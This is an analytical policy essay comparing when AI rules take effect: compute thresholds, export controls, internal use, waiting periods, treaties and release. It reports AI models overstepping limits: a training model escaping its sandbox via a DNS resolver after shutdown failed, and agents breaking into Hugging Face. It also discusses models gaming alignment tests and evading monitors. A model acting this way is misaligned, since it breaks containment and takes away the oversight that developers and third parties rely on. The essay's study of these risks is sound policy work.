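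The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, however much computing power had gone into the model. A company could therefore have put its weights on a public website, where people in China could download them, but would have needed a licence to send an unpublished copy to one customer in India. The exemption had a practical reason, since a licence can do little to contain a file that anyone can download. But it is the opposite of a rule based on release, such as California's SB 53, under which publishing weights brings extra duties.

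The bureau classified weights as "technology", although the same rule described AI models as "software programs". This classification could have mattered for foreign staff in the United States, because the definition of a deemed export covers technology but not object code. Giving a foreign researcher the password to the weights might therefore have counted as an export by itself.

Nobody ever had to comply with these requirements. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but earlier that month, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still mattered. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights.

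As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for AI model weights. Exporting weights can still require a licence if, for example, the recipient is under sanctions or the exporter knows that the model is for a prohibited military use. Some chip licences also have conditions that cover weights. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters using the January 2026 policy must verify restrictions on cloud services, including limits on transferring weights. Otherwise, the protection of unreleased weights depends mostly on companies' own security standards and on state and EU rules for securing them.

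### One model in several places

Suppose a company in California has trained an unreleased model that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Two thousand of its American employees use it every day, with most of its safeguards off. This may be the riskiest thing the company does, but it is not an export. Other activities involving the same company could be exports even if they added very little risk:

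| What happens | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| American staff use the model on servers in California | No | No |
| The company copies the weights to its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Usually not; the AI Diffusion Rule would have required one unless an exception applied |
| The company shows technical data to a foreign engineer in California | Yes, if the data counts as "technology" | It depends on the data and the engineer's country |
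| The company ships advanced chips to its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | No, if it qualifies for the exemption for American companies |
| A Malaysian data centre starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | It can count as a transfer within Malaysia | Yes |

Copying the weights to Malaysia adds some risk, because it gives thieves another place to steal them from. But the model is equally able to attack computers in either country, and equally likely to do something its developer did not intend. An export licence could require tighter security at the data centre, but it would not normally cover how the company's own staff use the model.

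### Model outputs and distillation

A foreign company can also gain from an American model without getting the chips or the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the developer may save much of the work of learning how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

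Export controls are badly suited to preventing distillation because they deal with one item at a time. An answer that explained how to build a controlled weapon component might count as controlled technology if the information was not already public. But a developer doing distillation can ask for ordinary things, such as solutions to maths problems and corrections to code. No single answer would need a licence, although a million of them together could transfer a valuable ability.

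Safeguards that begin at release do not solve the problem either. The American company has already deployed the model, but its filters mainly screen for dangerous requests, and these requests are not dangerous. The company could limit each customer's use or check who its customers are, but a determined developer could spread its questions over many accounts.

The Remote Access Security Act might eventually give the government a way to regulate deployment. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes the House bill as covering a foreign person's access to an item "through a network connection". If Congress passed the bill and the bureau put weights back on the control list, the bureau could perhaps argue that using a model over the internet is remote access to its weights. That would be a drastic step, since ordinary foreign subscriptions could then require export licenses, and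 the bill's supporters have mostly talked about chips.

The effect of such a control would depend on how important distillation is to Chinese developers' progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

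## Which rules begin when training starts?

Very few of the rules in force begin when training starts. The EU's duty to notify the Commission can apply before a very large training run starts, and from January 2027 New York will require large developers to register before they develop a frontier model in the state. Neither rule requires the company to ask permission. The strictest training rules exist only in proposed treaties. A US order that required companies to report large training runs lasted less than 15 months.

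Most of these rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but a company can estimate it before the model exists.

### Estimating compute before a run

The company works out how many operations the planned training run will take. If the total is above a threshold, the company has to notify the government, get permission or cancel the run, depending on the rule.

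Engineers estimate the number of operations in pretraining as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter.

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

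6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵) and below California's threshold for a frontier model (10²⁶). The run would take a little over seven weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. An inspector who knew how many chips the company had used, and for how long, could therefore check its estimate without seeing any code.

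Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the company's model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, the total would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴, well under the EU's threshold.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties and finds that most rely on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and governments can count chips because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The quality of the training data might be just as informative, but nobody has a standard way to measure it.

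### What the estimate misses

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training material. Suppose the company gives its model a million tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, and learning from all of them takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴. The total is only 18% of the operations used in pretraining, but this training could turn a model that answers questions into an agent that breaks into computers. The company may also not know the total in advance, since it can keep training as long as the model keeps improving.

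Distillation can make a capable model look small when measured by training compute. If the company's large model generated two trillion tokens of synthetic data for a new model with 10 billion parameters, training the new model would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, 1/150 of the number for the large model. Generating the data would take over six times as many operations as the training itself, so it matters whether a rule counts them. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation, along with fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment".

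Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, is hard to regulate by counting operations. Training the large model on 500 million tokens about dangerous viruses would add 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a thirty-thousandth of the original total, so a rule that counted only the new training would not apply. Counting the original training too would make the rule cover this case, but it would also cover a shop that fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about shoes.

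A company can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies. This computing happens after training, so an estimate made before training leaves it out. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include run-time computing, or even training after pretraining.

### The US order of 2023

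President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 1,000 times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

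Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The government could therefore learn where a large training run was possible, even if it did not know of any such run.

The order used the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies, but it did not let officials block a training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the requirement into quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California and New York later used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their definitions of a frontier model.

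### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", which seems to include training, but Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

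Article 3 does not specify who must be able to use the system. A model that only the developer's staff can use has arguably been "made available for use", so the convention may cover internal deployment more easily than California's definition, which requires that the model be made available to a third party.

The exception for testing could cover some sandbox escapes. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images in some of its recent incidents. Privacy is a human right, so a country could reasonably apply the convention to tests that carry this risk, even if nobody is using the model yet. The convention would be harder to apply to an escape that affected only a company's servers.

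The Council of Europe's AI convention does not ban any training or set a compute threshold. Each country must consider whether to ban or suspend particular *uses* of AI that are incompatible with human rights. Countries can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks from those companies in another way, and the convention does not cover national defence. Its *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on the dangers of frontier AI, among the negotiators' inspirations. But the convention is meant to protect people's rights, so a company that trained a very dangerous model inside a secure sandbox would probably have no duties under it.

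### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. Their draft divides training runs by size:

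- Below 10²² operations, anyone can train a model without approval. A hundred H100s could perform this many operations in about three days.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the coalition must approve the run and monitor it.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.

The model with 200 billion parameters would be 18 times over the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, are also over it. People could keep using both, because the ban applies only to new training, but no one could train another model on that scale.

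Article IV of a similar draft treaty, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more detail on how monitoring would work. A country would have to hand over checkpoints from an approved run on request, including the finished model. If these showed worrying abilities or behaviour, an international agency could order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs. The agency would not share its information about declared runs with other countries unless it found a violation.

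Some restrictions in MIRI's proposed agreement begin before training. A better training method could make every run below the limit more dangerous, so the agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. A scientist could violate this ban without using any chips. To enforce it, the coalition would depend on interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, which seem much less reliable than counting chips.

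### A treaty that lets training continue

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

This makes the treaty depend on tests that are not yet very good. The UK's AI Security Institute has itself said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. A model that does badly on a biology test is probably not much use to a bioterrorist, but a good score does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because answering exam questions is different from helping a novice in a laboratory.

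Scholefield and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. Righetti, one of the researchers they cite, wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have also written treaty proposals, think developers should have to show that a model is safe. The choice matters most when the evidence is poor, because most runs will probably continue if the institutes have to prove danger, and most will probably stop if developers have to prove safety.

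Other proposals in the same review set the first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and some would also move the largest projects to an international laboratory. Under a plan by Bilge, only a joint laboratory could use more than 10²³ operations to train a model, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. Only the joint laboratory could therefore build the model with 200 billion parameters.

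| Treaty | What it bans | What it monitors | Can existing models still run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No training; countries consider bans on some uses | Risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law, mostly after a system becomes available | Yes, unless a country bans the use |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | New training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations; AI chips | Yes |
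| Conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed ban, but institutes can pause development | Development above a compute threshold | Probably, since the threshold applies to development |

### The training run that reached the internet

One argument for rules that begin with training is that a model can affect the outside world before its training is over. Kahn reports that on 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating sent queries to a public chatbot while working on a search task without internet access. The model had found that it could send them through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find one another.

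OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

The access was limited, and sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face. But this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since it announced stricter controls in August, and the company acknowledged that it "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". A rule that began at release or at internal use would have come too late. A rule like the 2023 order would have applied in time, but reporting the run's size to the government would not have stopped the model from using the DNS resolver. To prevent an escape, a training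 rule has to cover how the company contains the model as well as how much compute it uses.

OpenAI had already treated larger runs more cautiously than smaller ones. After its two-week pause in the summer, it voluntarily kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller ones first, to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the model was aligned.

By late October, OpenAI had rebuilt its training environments to work offline and used its strongest models to attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the attacks involved escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and passing messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The company points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, so containment has to work even if the model behaves badly.

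### Safety cases for training

The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September, eight days after the escape, call for safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Other industries have used safety cases since 1965, beginning with nuclear power, but researchers adapted them for frontier AI with deployment in mind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of that work, quotes a definition in which a safety case shows that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm "if it is deployed". A safety case for training is harder to write because the model keeps changing, and an argument that was sound for one checkpoint may be wrong for another a few days later.

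OpenAI's guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the review process. After the training team writes its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a "dissent report", to which the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

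Several requirements continue during the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every run it affects. OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. The company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

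The individual vetoes improve on the Preparedness Framework, which lets the company's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The guidelines also start with reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. That makes some sense, since a model in pretraining has no tools it could use to escape, but it means OpenAI can build a much larger model before it has to justify training it further.

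It is also unclear how outsiders would check such a case. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks the science can't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or disprove. A model may score well on alignment tests because it is aligned, or because training taught it to do well on those tests.

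### Objections to limiting training

Training limits based on compute can cover harmless models. The lowest threshold in the treaty proposals, 10²¹ operations, would cover a model with one billion parameters and 170 billion training tokens, which many university groups could train. Scholefield and colleagues answer that compute is only an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine. That is a good answer for a treaty that requires audits, but not for a ban, which would stop the model from being trained before anyone could examine it. Scher and colleagues defend their low limit by arguing that no one knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. How convincing this is depends mostly on how likely one thinks the disaster is.

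Limits can also miss dangerous models, especially as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil would have countries meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Heim and Koessler, who have studied compute thresholds, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. PauseAI, a campaign group, would also consider a model's number of parameters and the abilities its developer expects it to have, though the group admits that abilities are hard to predict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might be much more capable than one trained with the same number in 2025. Their research ban is meant to slow such improvements, but lowering a threshold does not affect models that people have already trained.

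To verify compliance under the plan, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new chips as factories make them. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Monitors would then have to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because much of the training consists of running a model. Aaron Scher concedes in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. He discusses penalties for cheating that range from sanctions to destroying a country's AI infrastructure, so a mistake by the monitors could have very serious consequences.

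The broadest objection is that the world would lose the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would deprive society of useful capabilities, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these harms, and they point out that people could keep using the AI they already have. They also agree that one country should not expect to solve the problem by stopping alone. In late 2025, they estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

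Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. A treaty that included China would answer the first argument if the verification worked. Amodei does want to slow AI progress, however, and proposes laws that would limit its speed and prevent models from improving their successors in an uncontrolled loop.

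Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece 2026). The delay gives researchers some time to study a model before using it to build the next one. But the 14 days begin when training ends, and the quoted promise does not clearly cover checkpoints that staff may be using before then, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

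## Which trigger would catch a dangerous model before release?

A rule based on training compute would apply to a dangerous model months before release, but the government would learn almost nothing from it about what the model could do. A capability threshold is based more directly on the danger, but it works only if the company tests the model early, and the company may not have to share the result with any outsider. In the second half of 2026, several people and companies proposed new triggers. Most would apply before release, but all have loopholes.

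### A worked example

In this invented example, a large Californian company starts a training run on day 0 that will take more than 10²⁶ operations. On day 60 it puts the model in a sandbox with refusals turned off, and tests soon show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The model writes code for the company's staff from day 90, and from day 100 it advises researchers on training its successor. The company releases the model on day 180.

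| Trigger | When it first applies | What an overseer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Day 0, or earlier if the rule covers planned runs | That a very large training run exists, and roughly how large |
| Capability threshold | Day 60 at the earliest, once a test shows the ability | The company learns that the model can hack; a government may not |
| "Extensive" internal use | Day 90 at the earliest, and later if use spreads slowly | California gets a confidential summary of any risk assessment the company has made, up to three months later |
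| Transfer of weights | The day the weights leave the country, which may never come | Where the weights are going and who will receive them, if the transfer needs a licence |
| Release | Day 180 | The public gets a report on the model's uses, risks and test results |

The compute rule comes first, but the government would get the same notice about a harmless model of the same size.

The capability threshold takes effect only when the company's tests detect an ability, which may be after the model gains it. If the company had first tested for hacking on day 85, its policy would have required nothing extra on day 84, when the model was just as dangerous. Early testing can work, though. OpenAI tightened security around Astra before release because preliminary evidence suggested it might be at the Critical level.

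California's rule on internal use could start to apply on day 90. But if the company sent its last quarterly summary on day 85, the state might not hear about the model until the next one is due, around day 176, four days before release.

A transfer rule might never apply, because the company can keep the weights in California. Officials can still use export controls to hold up a release, but only if they know about the model. The US government held up Claude Fable this way in 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the gap between companies' internal and public models.

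None of these triggers begins on day 100, although bad advice that day could affect a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the EU, Californian and New York rules and in the Senate bill on AI risk. All three gaps appear in the example.

The first is unclear scope. From day 100 the model is doing what the company would call research and development, but it is also doing work the company relies on. It is unclear whether a rule that exempts research but covers operational use applies to a model used for both. The same problem arises on day 90 if the company says its engineers are only trying the model out.

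Another gap comes from applying fixed checks to systems that keep changing. Customers want a product to stay the same from week to week, so companies sell distinct versions, but an internal model can change at any time. Suppose the company assesses its model on day 90. Over the next month, it trains the model further on its own code and connects it to other agents, and three teams make their own variants. The assessment then no longer matches any version in use.

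A company may not have to repeat its assessment when it changes a model. California and New York let each developer set out in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must reassess a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their safety argument has been "materially undermined". A company that made 50 small changes could judge each one immaterial and so avoid reassessment.

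The third gap is that regulators cannot see which models exist. After day 180, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors will notice if the model does something alarming. Before then, the state mostly depends on the company for information. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information about a model to show that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until it has shown this. Even with the Senate bill's power to request a model's weights, officials would have to know which company to ask.

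This third gap seems the most serious, because even a precise definition of "extensively" wouldn't help a regulator who had never heard of the model. With a notice on day 0, even one that gave only the size of the run, officials would know to ask about the model on day 60.

### Extending SB 53 to training and testing

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation. OpenAI had originally opposed the law and was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to it, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

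OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would also require stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

In the example, monitoring would begin on day 0 and start to matter around day 60, when the model gets tools. If an agent tried and failed to break into another company's server on day 75, the attempt might still count as an incident, because the definition covers conduct that "could" succeed. That is a big improvement on SB 53's current definition, which mostly requires an injury or a risk of catastrophe.

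The definition would also exclude an agent that took over the developer's own training computers and a model that gave bad advice about its successor, because neither would have involved a third party. The amendment would need to make companies report what they find through monitoring, since monitoring alone does not inform the state.

The costs are significant. OpenAI says its own new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and "require meaningful compute" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*). Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that smaller competitors may find such costs harder to absorb. That is a fair reason to question OpenAI's motives, but it is less of a problem if the amendment applies only to large developers, as many of SB 53's duties do.

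The easiest way to evade the rule would be to monitor badly. A company that chose a weak monitor, or set it to raise an alert only in extreme cases, would find few incidents to report. The state could make this harder by having auditors stage fake escapes and count how many the monitor catches.

### A waiting period before internal use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait. During training, the company would regularly save checkpoints and send an auditor a "hash" of each one it might want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different hash, so the auditor could later confirm which checkpoint the company was using without ever holding the model.

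For a set number of days after filing the hash, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or long tasks, take longer to appear in more capable models.

The rule would cover a whole family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A developer that wrongly said its model wasn't covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another AI model.

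Suppose that on day 80 the company in the example files the hash of the checkpoint its staff want to use. With a 10-day wait, they can start using it on day 90 as planned, so the rule barely affects them. With a 90-day wait, they can't use it for coding or advice until day 170.

The proposal avoids some of the trouble with "extensive" use, because a single engineer using the model for ordinary work would break the rule. It also partly addresses the problem of changing systems, since a model with new weights needs a new hash. But giving the same weights more tools, or running 1,000 copies instead of ten, leaves the hash unchanged.

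The wait would not stop training. annawang considered also blocking the next checkpoint, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A block could also let better training methods accumulate during the delay and cause a larger jump in capabilities afterwards. Sandbox tests would also continue during the wait, so the rule would do little to prevent an escape on day 75.

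A long wait also delays fixes. If staff discovered on day 175 that the model sometimes deleted their files, the corrected version would have to wait another 90 days. The emergency exception might not cover such an ordinary fault, in which case staff would have to choose between the faulty model and an older one.

A company could try to get around the rule by calling useful work a safety test. For example, it could have the model repair real bugs and say it was studying how the model behaves in realistic conditions. It could also use training this way, by choosing reinforcement learning tasks from its own backlog of programming work and keeping the finished code.

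Amodei has proposed a narrower wait of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to using a new model for AI research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, though Amodei says it could get longer. If training counts as finished on day 90, a 14-day wait starting then would delay the model's first advice on its successor from day 100 to day 104.

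In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested these waits in a model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had argued for gaining. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level, for which the waits would total only 84 days.

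These are good objections to using a short wait to slow AI down. They matter less if the purpose is to catch one dangerous model, because even 10 days of testing is ten times as long as the 24 hours Anthropic spent checking Claude Mythos Preview.

### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, prefers a much longer delay. Its best guess in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

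If the model in the example finishes training on day 90, it can't help with AI research until about day 360. It could write code for the company's billing system on day 90, but not for the company's training software. The public would get the model six months before the company's own researchers could use it for their main work. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage, since society would have more time to respond. Under the rule, models would also take longer to become capable enough to sabotage research or shape their successors to suit their own goals.

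They add that the limit would have the largest effect if AI research were accelerating quickly. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development has less reason to object, because on that view the newest model adds little to that research.

To enforce the limit, auditors would have to read records of what a model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Even if everyone was honest, an exemption for safety research might let the model advise on its successor's safety training, where bad advice could do the most harm.

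Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. The obvious way to cheat is to disguise this research as something else, and they say such work is hard to define crisply. Under their plan, companies would log every job they run, auditors would check the classifications, and the public would see descriptions of a random sample of the projects that supposedly don't improve capabilities. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They also warn that executives might lie, or that staff might hide work from executives.

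The AI Futures Project is unsure which limit is better. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of its members, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), consider a cap on research computing about as good as a delay, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two. But a cap alone would not keep the dangerous model in the example away from its successor.

Either limit would slow American companies, and China might not slow down with them. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States halted completely. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that slowing down may reduce the country's overall speed little or not at all, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Whatever China does, people waiting for a drug or a scientific result from better AI would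 still have to wait longer.

### Compulsory government testing

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for legally required government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities whose risks nobody understands well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that developers lack. For example, an intelligence agency could test a model's hacking against attack methods it would never share with a company. Amodei made a similar proposal in June, comparing frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests.

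In the example, a test starting on day 150 would give officials about a month to learn that the model can break into well-defended networks. This could prevent a disaster on day 180. But by then the staff would have had the model for 60 days, so the test would come too late to prevent the internal misuse that METR warned about.

Microsoft also proposes limits on AI research that would tighten as models become more capable and work more independently. These limits could apply earlier, but Microsoft wants to preserve "human-directed, AI-assisted research", and a researcher who asks the model for advice on day 100 is doing that kind of research.

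Governments would need secure buildings, computers and skilled testers, and would have to compete with AI companies for the testers. They would also need to work quickly, because if testing pushed the release back to day 210, only the company could use the model for 120 days instead of 90. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless companies also slow down development and internal use, since otherwise the gap between internal and public models widens.

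A company could avoid the test by never releasing the model. It might also argue that a slightly weaker model isn't "frontier-defining", or that giving a model to 40 business partners isn't a release. The law could close the last two loopholes with clear definitions, but it would need a different trigger to cover models that are never released.

### Rules based on what a model can access

A rule could instead depend on what a model has permission to do, whoever is using it. Kwon and Casper suggest several conditions, including whether a system does important work the company relies on, whether it can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards.

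The last condition would apply on day 60, when the company turns off the model's refusals. The rule would apply again on day 90, when the model gets access to the company's code. A company might have to complete a review before it let a model change training code, start a training run, read another model's weights or connect to the internet. Unlike a waiting period, a review requirement would also cover an old model that gained new permissions.

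Companies already control access to their computers with accounts and permissions, so part of the mechanism exists. An auditor could compare the records of those permissions with the reviews. But companies change permissions all the time, and reviewing every change would slow ordinary engineering for little benefit, so the rule would need to be limited to fairly capable models and a short list of dangerous permissions.

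A review of permissions would also miss some of the model's influence. On day 100 the model needs no special access to give advice. An engineer could paste code the model wrote into a system the model isn't allowed to access, or a company could divide a job among five agents, none with enough access to require a review. Agents also don't always stay within the access they have, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Reviewing permissions is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring.

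Kwon and Casper note that regulators can't easily verify a company's account of what its systems do, so they suggest a limit on the total computing power used to run a model, which is harder to disguise. Suppose the limit is 10²³ operations and the model in the example has 200 billion parameters, so it takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to process a token. If 2,000 agents each process five million tokens a day from day 90, they reach the limit 25 days later, on day 115. Ten agents working at the same rate would take more than 13 years, even if all ten had permission to change training code. A limit like this is good for detecting heavy use but could easily miss the most dangerous use.

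### The case for release

Release is useful as the main trigger partly because it is easy to observe. A company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. On day 180, a regulator can check whether the company has published the required report. No equivalent public event happens on day 60 or day 90.

A release rule also interferes little with research. In the example, the company might make dozens of checkpoints and discard nearly all of them, but it would have to publish a report on only one. Kwon and Casper accept that rules on internal systems could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments if lawmakers write them badly.

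Most of the model's users, including most of those who want to misuse it, will first be able to use it at release. Until day 180, the company can identify every user. If the main danger is a stranger asking the model to hack a hospital, release is the right time to require filters and checks on customers.

But the model in the example is also dangerous from day 60, when it could escape, and from day 90, when an employee could misuse it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky private uses as well as public releases. A rule that applies only at release can make matters worse by giving the company a reason not to release its best model. The public would then know less about what AI can do, and outside researchers and defenders would have to work with weaker models. *Beware delaying public deployment* is tentative about how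 these drawbacks compare with the benefits of delay, and accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* to keep release as the trigger but apply it to internal research too. Companies could use only publicly released models for AI research, so the model in the example couldn't advise on its successor until day 180. This is simple, and outsiders could at least see which models were eligible. But the company might release the model on day 90 to avoid the wait, which would give attackers a powerful hacking tool three months earlier. It might also release a version with strong filters and let its researchers use the same model without them, much as Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone and gives Mythos 5 to a few. The rule would have to define whether the filtered and unfiltered versions count as the same model.

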